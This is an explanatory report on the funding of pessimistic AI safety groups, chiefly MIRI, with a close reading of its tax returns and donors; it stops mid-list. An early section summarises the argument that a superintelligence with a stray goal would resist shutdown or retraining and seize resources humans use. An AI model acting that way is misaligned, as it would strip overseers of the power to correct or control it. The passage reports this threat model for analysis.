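# How the most pessimistic AI safety organizations have been funded

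## Which organizations are the most pessimistic, and what would it mean for alarm to be rewarded?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People who work in it generally think a catastrophe is possible but disagree, often widely, about how likely it is. The leaders of a few organizations, the most pessimistic in the field, say that AI will probably kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building systems much more capable than people. The best known of these organizations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Others are Conjecture, a London startup, and campaign groups such as ControlAI.

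MIRI and the campaign groups are funded by gifts and grants, and Conjecture raised money from venture capitalists, so people may wonder whether frightening the public brings in funding. That suspicion is common, and AI companies face it too. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many readers took his post for either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A company that sells AI might gain from such talk because it makes the product sound powerful. A nonprofit that wants governments to ban the product would have to gain mostly through its donors.

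### Why some researchers expect AI to be fatal by default

"By default" means if companies carry on as they are and governments do not step in. The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in every kind of ability, including science, business and war. MIRI staff set out the argument for general readers in *The Problem*, published on the institute's website in February 2025.

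The argument begins with the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is far easier than enlarging a brain. AI has already passed the human level in Go, where AlphaGo Zero started with no record of human play and surpassed every human player in three days. An AI that is good at AI research could also help to improve itself, and each improvement would speed up the next.

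MIRI next claims that a very capable system will behave as if it wants things. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings but pursues a win relentlessly, finding another plan if an opponent blocks one. Companies try to build the same persistence into their systems because long and difficult tasks require it.

Much then depends on whether engineers can choose what the system pursues, and MIRI's researchers think they cannot. Engineers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a vast set of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can yet read the system's goals from those numbers. MIRI's staff compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise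 leave an AI with a goal that produces good behavior during training but not later.

A stray goal would matter less if people could correct it, but being switched off or retrained would keep an AI from reaching almost any goal it had. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) had already argued that although there is no reason to expect a machine to lust for power, nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources, and humans are using those resources. Finally, engineers usually make a technology reliable by fixing it after it fails, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again.

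One can accept much of this and still put the risk far below 50%. The estimate depends largely on whether developers will learn to shape an AI's goals, and to check that they have succeeded, before the systems become too capable to correct. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that disaster is likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. MIRI starts from a similar view, but its researchers place very little hope in any countermeasures that could be ready within the decade.

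### A test for pessimism

People in the field often state their view as a "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautioned that no scientific method exists for working out the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others mean something wider. A fine ranking of organizations by p(doom) would therefore be worth little. A single threshold is more robust, so an organization counts as pessimistic here if its leaders publicly say that catastrophe from advanced AI is more likely than not on the present course.

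MIRI passes easily. In October 2026 a podcast host asked its president, Nate Soares, whether he saw a greater than 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. He answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point," as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. *The Problem*, which Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky helped write, gives a higher figure. It says MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reposted it on the forum LessWrong that August. The two figures are compatible because Soares was talking about the next ten years, while the 90% has no deadline and assumes that governments fail to act. Soares also told the host that he does not think the outcome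 is inevitable, which is why the test includes the words "on the present course".

Conjecture is a less clear case. According to the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), its then chief executive, Connor Leahy, told a parliamentary committee on December 1, 2025, that if systems able to outcompete any human existed and people did not control them, it would be "hard to imagine a future that goes well for humanity". He added that superintelligence could arrive by 2030 and that developers have no safe way to build it. His warning was conditional, and he attached no probability to it. By April 15, 2026, he had left Conjecture for ControlAI. According to the Canadian Senate's *Evidence* (2026), he said that day that such systems would likely drive humanity to extinction and that experts widely expect the first of them within two to five years. Together, these claims make extinction more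 likely than not, or close to it. On that reading Conjecture passes, though with less certainty than MIRI.

The threshold leaves out many people whom most would call alarmed. Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios also listed Elon Musk, at up to 20%, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with a figure of 25%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, at 10% to 20%. Hinton is hard to place because *The Problem* quotes him in April 2024 as thinking the risk "more than 50%". Wanting a ban isn't enough to meet the threshold either, since a person who put the chance of extinction at one in ten could reasonably support one. ControlAI's campaign home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition and compares the danger to nuclear war but gives no odds, so the case for counting ControlAI as pessimistic rests on what leaders such as Leahy have said.

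Alarm here means believing that AI catastrophe is highly probable, saying so publicly, and pressing for urgent action. A researcher who privately expects catastrophe but publishes only theorems is a pessimist who has not raised an alarm. The distinction between pessimism and alarm matters a good deal for MIRI.

### The organizations and their funders

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it took its present name in 2013. Soares left Google to join it in 2014. For most of its history MIRI was a small research group. Its main program, Agent Foundations, was mathematical work on how an ideally reliable reasoning system would operate. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) dated this period from 2000 to about 2022 and described its work since then as raising an alarm about the race to superintelligence. That work has included a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares,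 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and a draft international agreement to halt the race. MIRI still supports a little technical research.

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022 as a for-profit company for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built freely available language models. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end. Alfour also helped found ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers in several countries to prohibit superintelligence. Leahy advised ControlAI while he ran Conjecture, and ControlAI's profile *Connor Leahy* now lists him as its US executive director.

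The largest institutional funder is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which researches causes and recommends grants. It began funding AI safety in 2015. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it. In 2025, Open Philanthropy also directed over $200 million from other donors.

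Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other major donor. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant-selection process that distributes mainly his money. Other individual donors have also been important, including several who made their fortunes in cryptocurrency.

### How the money arrives

A nonprofit may spend a grant for *general support* on any of its activities. A *restricted gift* must be used for a stated purpose or held until a stated date. General support reveals much less about what a donor wanted to fund than a gift restricted to a purpose such as mathematics. MIRI's middle projection for 2026 was a budget of about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Someone who gave general support that year paid for some of each, but may have cared about only one. The "research" category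 can also mislead, because it includes most of MIRI's work on treaties and policy.

*Reserves* are money on hand, which nonprofits often measure by how many years of spending it would cover. MIRI aims for two years, or $16 million at $8 million a year. It expected to finish 2025 with $10 million, enough for fifteen months, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million.

Part of that target was to come from a *matching grant*, in which a funder promises to add to what other donors give, up to a limit. SFF offered to match donations to MIRI dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million, so MIRI needed $4.4 million from donors to reach $6 million. The size of a matching grant therefore depends on other donors as well as the funder.

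Reserves can also make a group's income in a given year a poor guide to its popularity with donors. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 left MIRI with enough reserves that it ran no fundraiser for six years. Low income during that time could mean that donors had lost interest or that MIRI hadn't asked them for money.

### Three things that "alarm is rewarded" could mean

People who say that doom sells may mean any of three things, and one can be true while the others are false. For instance, when funding for AI safety is rising fast, an alarmed group could grow every year even though each of its funders would rather have backed a calmer one.

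One claim is that an organization's income rises as its warnings grow stronger. MIRI is a good test because its public role changed so much around 2022. Contributions that rose after the change would support the claim, especially if they rose faster than those of calmer groups. Flat or falling contributions would count against it, provided that MIRI was asking for money at the time. The comparison with other groups is essential, because a group whose income doubles while giving to the whole field triples is receiving a smaller share. Timing alone proves little, since a rise in cryptocurrency prices makes some donors richer, and progress in AI makes some more worried whatever MIRI says. Tuna, for example, said that she did not at first fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI, but came to feel it as she watched the technology advance and trusted the people closest to the work.

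Another claim is that a funder choosing between two equally able applicants prefers the more alarmed one. Income figures cannot settle this, since they do not show who else applied or how good they were. An ideal test would compare two groups that differ only in outlook, but such pairs hardly exist. The next best evidence is a funder's written reasons, especially where they separate a *research-quality judgment* (how good and how relevant the applicant's work is) from a *risk-level judgment* (how likely catastrophe is, or what the funder thinks of the applicant's own estimate). A funder who thought two groups' research equally good but gave more to the more pessimistic one, citing its pessimism, would support the claim. Grants that followed the funder's opinion of the research, whatever the applicant's outlook, would count against it, and so would a funder who marked an applicant down for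 sounding too certain. A funder who thinks the risk is high will naturally pay people to work on it, which rewards the choice of subject. It rewards alarm only if calmer people working on the same subject do worse.

The last claim is that individuals earn more by being alarmed. Testing it means comparing a person's salary, book royalties, speaking fees and, at a startup, shares with what that person could have earned otherwise, which for a former Google engineer is a lot. Pay above that level, or pay that rose as the person's warnings grew louder, would support the claim. Pay well below it would count against the claim, though people also want fame and influence, which tax returns don't record. Gioino reported that Soares has put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years because he doubts that he will live to use it. That is fairly good evidence that he believes what he says,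 but it doesn't show how much he is paid for saying it.

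## How can an outsider work out what a safety nonprofit received?

To test whether MIRI's income rose as its warnings grew stronger, an outsider needs its income figures. The best source for a US nonprofit is Form 990, a yearly return that it files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and must also show to the public. The news organization ProPublica collects these returns and posts the main figures online. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists MIRI's figures from 2010 to 2024. It also has returns going back to 2001, but figures from before 2010 appear only on the forms themselves.

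MIRI's finances, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Contributions | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 1.01 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 1.33 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
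| 2018 | 5.52 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.55 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

MIRI's contributions over the fifteen years total about $61.6 million, 42% of which came in 2021 alone. By 2024 they had dropped to $0.60 million, the lowest of any year. Readers would need to know how accountants arrived at these figures before concluding that MIRI's turn from research to public warning around 2022 drove donors away.

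### What the form contains

*Contributions* are gifts and grants. *Revenue* adds investment income, fees and sales, and subtracts any loss on assets that the nonprofit sold. Such losses made MIRI's revenue lower than its contributions in 2014 and 2021. The two figures are close in most years, but in 2024 MIRI earned $619,340 in interest and dividends, more than the $595,907 it received from donors. Its revenue that year was $1.53 million, so treating revenue as donations would overstate what donors gave by a factor of about two and a half.

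MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) gives a third figure for total revenue, $2,065,433. It differs from the Form 990 figure mainly because auditors count the rise in value of investments that MIRI still held, while Form 990 leaves it out. Only the contributions matter to the question of whether donors reward alarm.

*Net assets*, what the nonprofit owns minus what it owes, are a rough measure of its reserves. They include money that donors have restricted, which made up $6.25 million of MIRI's $15.24 million at the end of 2024. At that year's rate of spending, the unrestricted part would have covered about seventeen months and the total about twenty-eight. The longer estimate was better because nearly all of the restricted money became available the next day.

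The totals in the table come from Part I, on the form's first page. Part VIII divides revenue by source and has a line for noncash gifts, such as shares or tokens. Part IX covers spending, and Part X is the balance sheet, which separates restricted from unrestricted money. Part VII covers pay, and Schedule C, an attachment, covers lobbying.

Nonprofits list their large contributors in an attachment called Schedule B. Federal law requires public charities such as MIRI to give this list to the IRS but lets them remove names and addresses from the public copy, which protects people who want to support a cause without their employers or other fundraisers finding out. A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, must leave the names and addresses in.

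An outsider can sometimes find a donor through grantmakers' tax returns, because a US nonprofit that makes grants has to list the organizations to which it gave more than $5,000. Intellispect, a website that compiles these returns, matched eleven grants to MIRI in a single year, totaling $669,612. The returns don't always identify the person behind a grant. The grantmakers included the Schwab Charitable Fund, which gave $21,000, and the Morgan Stanley Global Impact Funding Trust, which gave $100,000. Both run *donor-advised funds*, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts that the charity then makes in its own name.

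### Spreading the gift of 2021

A single gift causes the largest distortion in the table. In May 2021, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens to MIRI, which sold them for $15,592,829 (MIRI, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, 2021). The donor's terms allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of this in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 from 2025.

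Accountants count a gift as income when the donor makes it, even if the nonprofit has to wait years to spend it, so the whole gift went into the 2021 figure. When another $2.5 million became available in each later year, MIRI's accountants moved it from the restricted column to the unrestricted one, which did not add to that year's contributions.

To undo this, an outsider can take the gift out of 2021 and count each part in the year MIRI could spend it. The amount to take out is $16,085,297, slightly more than the sale price. MIRI's time-restricted money was $11,085,297 at the end of 2022 and $8,585,297 at the end of 2023, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024). A year later it was $6,085,297. The balance fell by exactly $2.5 million a year, so the original value comes from adding back releases of that size for 2021 and 2022.

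That is $492,468 above the sale price. MIRI had recorded the tokens at their value on arrival, and they were worth less by the time it sold them. The explanation fits the 2021 return, in which MIRI reported a loss of $495,133 on the sale of assets. The calculation for 2021 is therefore

$25,771,321 − $16,085,297 + $2,500,000 = $12,186,024.

Subtracting only the sale price would give $12.7 million, which counts the loss on the tokens as money from other donors. The table below applies the same method to the later years and adds 2025, for which MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* lists $2,289,956 in contributions and grants.

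| Year | Contributions as recorded ($ millions) | With the gift spread out ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25.77 | 12.19 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 4.10 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 3.70 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 3.10 |
| 2025 | 2.29 | 8.38 |

Recorded contributions fell by 98% between 2021 and 2024. If the gift is spread over several years, the drop is 75%. That is still large, but an organization operating on $3 million to $4 million a year plus savings is in a very different position from one that has lost its support.

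The spread figures are a poor guide to what donors thought in a given year. The anonymous investor made one decision in 2021, before MIRI's turn to public warning, so the $2.5 million in 2024 is not a sign of approval for what MIRI was doing that year. The jump in 2025 would mislead even more, since nearly three-quarters of the $8.38 million came from terms set four years earlier (and $492,468 of it had already gone when the tokens lost value). The spread column is better for judging whether MIRI was short of money, while the recorded column is better for judging how donors responded to events, with the 2021 gift kept in mind.

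### Schedule A and the missing $20 million

A later return gives a different figure for 2021. Schedule A of MIRI's Form 990 for 2024 lists contributions for each of the last five years. It gives $5,307,865 for 2021, which is $20,463,456 less than MIRI reported at the time.

US law treats a nonprofit that depends on a few rich people as a private foundation, which faces stricter rules than a public charity. MIRI uses Schedule A to show that it is a public charity, by passing a test of how much of its support comes from the public. The IRS tells nonprofits to leave "unusual grants" out of this test because these large, unexpected gifts from outsiders could make a charity with many supporters look like one person's foundation.

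MIRI's 2024 return does not identify the unusual grants, but one can work out what they were. The day before MIRI announced the anonymous gift, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given it 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159. Adding this to the recorded value of the anonymous gift gives

$16,085,297 + $4,378,159 = $20,463,456,

which matches the missing amount to the dollar. A match that exact is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it also confirms the value used to spread the gift. Intellispect's extract of the 2021 return fits as well, with $20,584,938 in noncash gifts, slightly more than the two together.

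Everyone else gave the remaining $5.3 million in 2021. Contributions in 2022 were $1.6 million, so even excluding the two windfalls, they fell by about 70%.

For the test, MIRI added up its contributions for 2020 to 2024, excluding unusual grants, and got $16,327,484. Investment income of $1,741,506 brought its total support to $18,068,990. Under the *2% rule*, gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of that total, or about $361,380 over the five years. MIRI subtracted the $4,378,600 above that limit from its contributions, which left $11,948,884 of public support, or 66.13% of total support.

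The pass mark is one-third, so MIRI passed easily. If it had counted the two cryptocurrency gifts, the total would have been about $38.5 million, most of both gifts would have exceeded the 2% limit, and the public share would have dropped to roughly 35%, just above the pass mark.

A nonprofit can get most of its money from one funder and still look broadly supported on Schedule A, because the 2% limit does not apply to money from governments or other publicly supported charities, however much they give. MIRI's 66.13% is therefore not the share of its money that came from small donors. MIRI described a 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy as worth about $7.7 million. If the whole grant had counted as one private donor's money, MIRI would have had to subtract more than $7 million for it, but it subtracted only $4.4 million for all its donors combined. At least about $3 million of the grant must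 therefore have counted as public support, perhaps because it passed through a charity that runs donor-advised funds.

### Money meant for someone else

Some of the money in MIRI's tax returns was meant for AI Impacts, a small group that studies strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI and received grants through MIRI for years. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended $100,000 over two years to "AI Impacts via the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", renewing support it first gave in December 2016. Small projects often use an established nonprofit in this way so that they don't have to set up their own. The established nonprofit reports the grants as contributions and the project's costs as expenses.

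The audited accounts make it possible to separate the two for 2023 and 2024. At the start of 2023, MIRI held $489,315 for AI Impacts. During the year it received $921,000 in restricted grants and released $3,493,445 from restriction. Of the money released, $2.5 million was the yearly portion of the anonymous gift, which leaves $993,445. If both the new grants and the $993,445 belonged to AI Impacts, the balance at the end of the year should have been

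$489,315 + $921,000 − $993,445 = $416,870,

and that is exactly what MIRI's accountants recorded. So 77% of MIRI's contributions in 2023 were for AI Impacts. The same calculation for 2024 gives $310,000, or 52%.

Without AI Impacts' money, MIRI's contributions were nearly the same in those two years, at $279,992 and $285,907. The apparent fall in its contributions, from $1.20 million to $0.60 million, came entirely from a drop in the money going to AI Impacts. Donors gave MIRI itself very little in either year, and it was running no fundraisers at the time. With the anonymous gift spread out as well, MIRI had about $2.8 million of its own in each year.

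MIRI's expenses need a similar correction, since they included roughly $1 million for AI Impacts in 2023 and $560,000 in 2024. Without these amounts, MIRI spent about $5.9 million in each year.

### Grants that last several years, and gifts that change in value

A funder usually announces a grant's full value once, even if it intends to pay over several years. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI's general support. If MIRI recorded all of it at once, the grant made up 64% of its contributions that year. If it recorded equal parts as they arrived, the 2017 share was 21%, and the rest of the grant is in the figures for 2018 and 2019. Under accounting rules, a recipient records a firm promise in full when the funder makes it, but if the funder attaches conditions, the recipient records the money only as it meets them.

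The returns sometimes show that a nonprofit did not record a whole grant in the year it was awarded. MIRI's total contributions in 2020 were $7.63 million, slightly less than the roughly $7.7 million that Open Philanthropy granted it that year. MIRI must therefore have recorded part of the grant in another year, most likely 2021, when ordinary contributions were still high. If so, part of the drop in 2022 was the end of a grant that Open Philanthropy had approved two years earlier. A chart that put the whole $7.7 million in 2020, when Open Philanthropy approved it, would overstate MIRI's income for that year.

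MIRI records gifts of cryptocurrency as contributions at their market value on the day of the gift, regardless of later price changes. That value is the right measure of a donor's generosity, but how much MIRI can spend depends on the price at which it sells the cryptocurrency.

Tokens that MIRI kept could also make its reserves look smaller than they were. Until the end of 2024, its accountants left them at their original value unless the price fell far enough to require a write-down. MIRI's holding of stellar lumens, a cryptocurrency, was recorded at $126,085 at three consecutive year-ends. A new accounting rule then required current prices, so MIRI raised the opening value of its cryptocurrency for 2025 by $201,261. Prices fell during the year, and the 2025 accounts include an unrealized loss of $131,059. None of this affected contributions, and the amounts are small for MIRI, but such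 differences would matter for a nonprofit that kept most of its savings in tokens.

### Checking against funders and against MIRI's own list

The public return omits donors' names, but an outsider can look for the same money in the databases where large grantmakers publish the amount, date, length and purpose of their grants. Open Philanthropy's database lists general support for MIRI along with narrower grants, such as $150,000 for an "AI safety retraining project". MIRI's audited accounts show that it still had $5,400 of restricted money for this project at the end of 2023, so the grant appears in both the grantmaker's records and MIRI's. It is best counted separately from general support. Grants that a database marks as going "via" MIRI are for another recipient.

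MIRI also publishes a list, *Top Contributors*, of people and organizations that have given $5,000 or more. On April 30, 2026, Open Philanthropy was first on the list with $15,925,143, followed by Buterin with $5,411,216 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $3,372,000.

The list is convenient, but it leaves out anyone who does not wish to be recognized. That includes the investor whose tokens MIRI valued at $16.1 million, who had given over $1 million before that and is therefore a larger donor than Open Philanthropy. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* fills part of the gap by describing its biggest donors without naming them all, and there the anonymous investor comes first. (MIRI dates this person's gifts to 2018 and 2021 on that page but to 2017 and 2021 in its announcement, so even its own pages need checking against each other.)

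The amounts on the list can differ from what a donor paid, because MIRI adds any matching funds that the donor's gift attracted. An earlier copy of the list showed $14,758,050 for Open Philanthropy, which is $1,167,093 less than the current figure. That increase is not enough to infer a new grant unless one also appears in Open Philanthropy's database. Several entries are intermediaries. Jaan Tallinn is listed under his own name with $1,631,447, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly his money, so most of its $3.4 million is probably his as well. Counting the names on the list would therefore overstate how many independent backers MIRI has.

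### Late returns and missing ones

Filings arrive slowly. MIRI's officers signed the 2024 return on November 7, 2025, more than ten months after the year ended. The auditors finished their report on 2025 in July 2026, and MIRI expects to publish the report on 2026 in late 2027. Until then, outsiders have to rely on announcements by MIRI and its donors to work out what it received in 2026.

A nonprofit's announced fundraising total may not match its audited accounts. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives a total of $3,409,437 for the 2025 fundraiser, but the audited contributions and grants for the whole of 2025 are more than $1.1 million lower. The figures are compatible because the announced total included matching money that had yet to arrive, and only $1,802,437 of it was direct donations from individuals. Comparing the announced total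 for 2025 with the recorded total for 2024 would therefore exaggerate the recovery in MIRI's funding.

A US nonprofit with revenue under $50,000 can notify the IRS that it still exists instead of filing a financial return, and one with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 may file a shorter form. A young campaign group can therefore leave almost no public record of its finances in its first years, when a single donor may be paying for everything.

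Conjecture is a London company, so it doesn't file a Form 990. British companies must file accounts, but small ones can keep most of their income and spending private, and the accounts record investors' money as share capital instead of contributions. Foreign nonprofits generally don't file a Form 990 either unless they have sought tax-exempt status in the United States. An outsider has to rely on what investors, grantmakers and the groups themselves choose to disclose, so the totals for these organizations are less certain than MIRI's and more likely to be too low.

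## Who paid for MIRI before 2016, and which private donors stayed?

For its first fifteen years MIRI lived mainly on gifts from individuals, and the earliest donors were backing an attempt to build advanced AI rather than warn about it. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to July 27, 2000, when Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses supplied its first money, though they do not appear on MIRI's public list of contributors. On its tax return the institute described its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky concluded only over the next few years that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

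### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the best-known early donor. In the winter of 2005–06 he matched $100,000 of other people's gifts, and he joined the institute's board of advisors that February. Thiel, and later his foundation, kept giving until 2015. MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000. MIRI received about $6.6 million in contributions from 2010 to 2015 alone, so the foundation supplied less than a quarter of what donors gave from 2006 to 2015.

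The institute also earned money from the Singularity Summit, a conference on AI and other future technologies that it ran from 2006 to 2012 and then sold to Singularity University, a separate organization. Ticket sales count as revenue but not as contributions, so the gap between the two on the institute's tax returns is a rough estimate of the Summit's income. The gap was $0.15 million in 2010, $0.29 million in 2011 and $0.62 million in 2012, when it made up 38% of revenue. It was still $0.39 million in 2013, perhaps because the payment for the Summit arrived that year, and was gone by 2014. The Summit's profit must have been smaller than these figures because conferences are expensive to run.

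### GiveWell's case against giving

By 2012, donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities, what it thought of the institute. Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, had already answered briefly on its blog that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good (GiveWell, 2010). In May 2012 he gave his full reasons on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which made three main objections to the institute's argument (Karnofsky, 2012).

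He supposed that the institute had built an AI it believed to be friendly and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

Karnofsky then argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out its own plans. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. He wrote that nearly all software worked as a tool, and that a very capable tool could help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent.

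Finally, he thought the institute's scenario was too specific. He saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would make extinction more likely.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organization. He thought it had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of success, and that its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational without the achievements to show it. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's budget. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause, but advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait. He rejected the argument that the stakes justified a gift even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success,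 and noted that its own leaders rejected it too.

Karnofsky objected mainly to the quality of the institute's research and to its team, rather than to its pessimism. His third objection did partly concern the level of risk, since he doubted that events would follow the course the institute feared. But he was more pessimistic than its staff about what would happen if their plan went ahead.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, read a draft and agreed that the complaints about past competence were largely correct, which Karnofsky counted in the institute's favor. Muehlhauser explained that the staff had spent more time building a movement than doing research because a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year. Yudkowsky defended the research itself. He argued that a planning tool would still have to model the world, choose among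 plans and explain them honestly to its user, and that making it do so safely would take the same specialists.

In the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), the institute's representatives wrote that the board had disclosed the theft even though it expected donors to punish the institute for it. The institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could eventually audit its books. Muehlhauser also argued there that governments could not enforce a worldwide ban on AI research, because it requires only a few computers rather than the rare materials needed for nuclear weapons. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt, but its donors were not funding such a campaign in 2012.

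The critique became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, so many of the institute's supporters must have read it. They kept giving, and contributions doubled between 2011 and 2013. In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Its income was therefore growing as it reduced its outreach, which fits poorly with the claim that alarm attracts money, though better management could explain the growth equally well.

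### Small donors and Elon Musk's grants

In the summer of 2015, MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors in its most successful fundraiser to that point, an average of about $2,400 per donor (Soares, 2015). The typical gift was probably much smaller, because large donors who would normally have offered matching funds gave directly instead. Soares had listed targets ranging from $250,000 for steady growth to $6 million for a second research team. The total passed the $500,000 target, which would let MIRI expand to ten core researchers, but fell well short of the next target of $1.5 million.

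MIRI later broke down its 2015 revenue of about $1.6 million into $960,000 from that year's two fundraisers, $467,000 from other donations and $167,000 from grants. Donations therefore made up nearly 90% of the total.

Some of the grant money came from Elon Musk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It then ran a competition for research grants, funded by $10 million from Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI's researchers received money from four of the grants and led the work on two of them.

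This support was modest. MIRI's list shows a total of $412,252 from the Future of Life Institute, less than the 2015 summer fundraiser brought in. MIRI had also helped to create the institute. Timelines credits the Singularity Summit with a key role in getting the physicist Max Tegmark interested in the subject, and so in the institute's founding. Tallinn, another founder, has named MIRI as a key source for his views on AI risk.

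### The donors who stayed

MIRI divides its large contributors into "recent" and "past". A recent contributor must have given at least $500 in the last five years, which is a low bar for someone whose lifetime total is in the hundreds of thousands. The Thiel Foundation is on the past list. Apart from Open Philanthropy and Vitalik Buterin, these were the largest recent contributors in April 2026:

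| Contributor | Kind of donor | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant-selection process | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Individual | $1,631,447 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Nonprofit | $1,101,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Pooled fund | $788,994 |
| Jed McCaleb | Individual | $773,137 |
| Loren Merritt | Individual | $750,000 |

Tallinn's support goes back at least to December 2010, when he and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 of other people's donations. Evans is also on the recent list, with $639,196. McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Mt. Gox, gave cryptocurrency worth about $500,000 in early 2014.

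The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on threats to human survival, gave MIRI $600,000 in 2019. MIRI expected the same amount in 2020 but received $300,000. Much of this was probably Tallinn's money as well, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says the money for the initiative's program of grants to organizations came from him. Andrew Critch, who co-founded the initiative and then established SFF with Tallinn's support, had been a research fellow at MIRI.

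The Long-Term Future Fund is more independent of Tallinn because it pools gifts from many people. Its grants to MIRI included $50,000 in April 2019 and $100,000 in April 2020. SFF did direct about $2.8 million of Tallinn's money to the fund between 2021 and 2023, though.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

Tallinn relies on a group of assessors, called recommenders, to choose most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grants. The recommenders change from round to round. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) calls this method the S-Process, short for "simulation process".

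1. Each recommender studies the applicants and states how valuable the first dollar to each one would be, how fast the value of further dollars would fall, and when more money would be of no use.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their figures.
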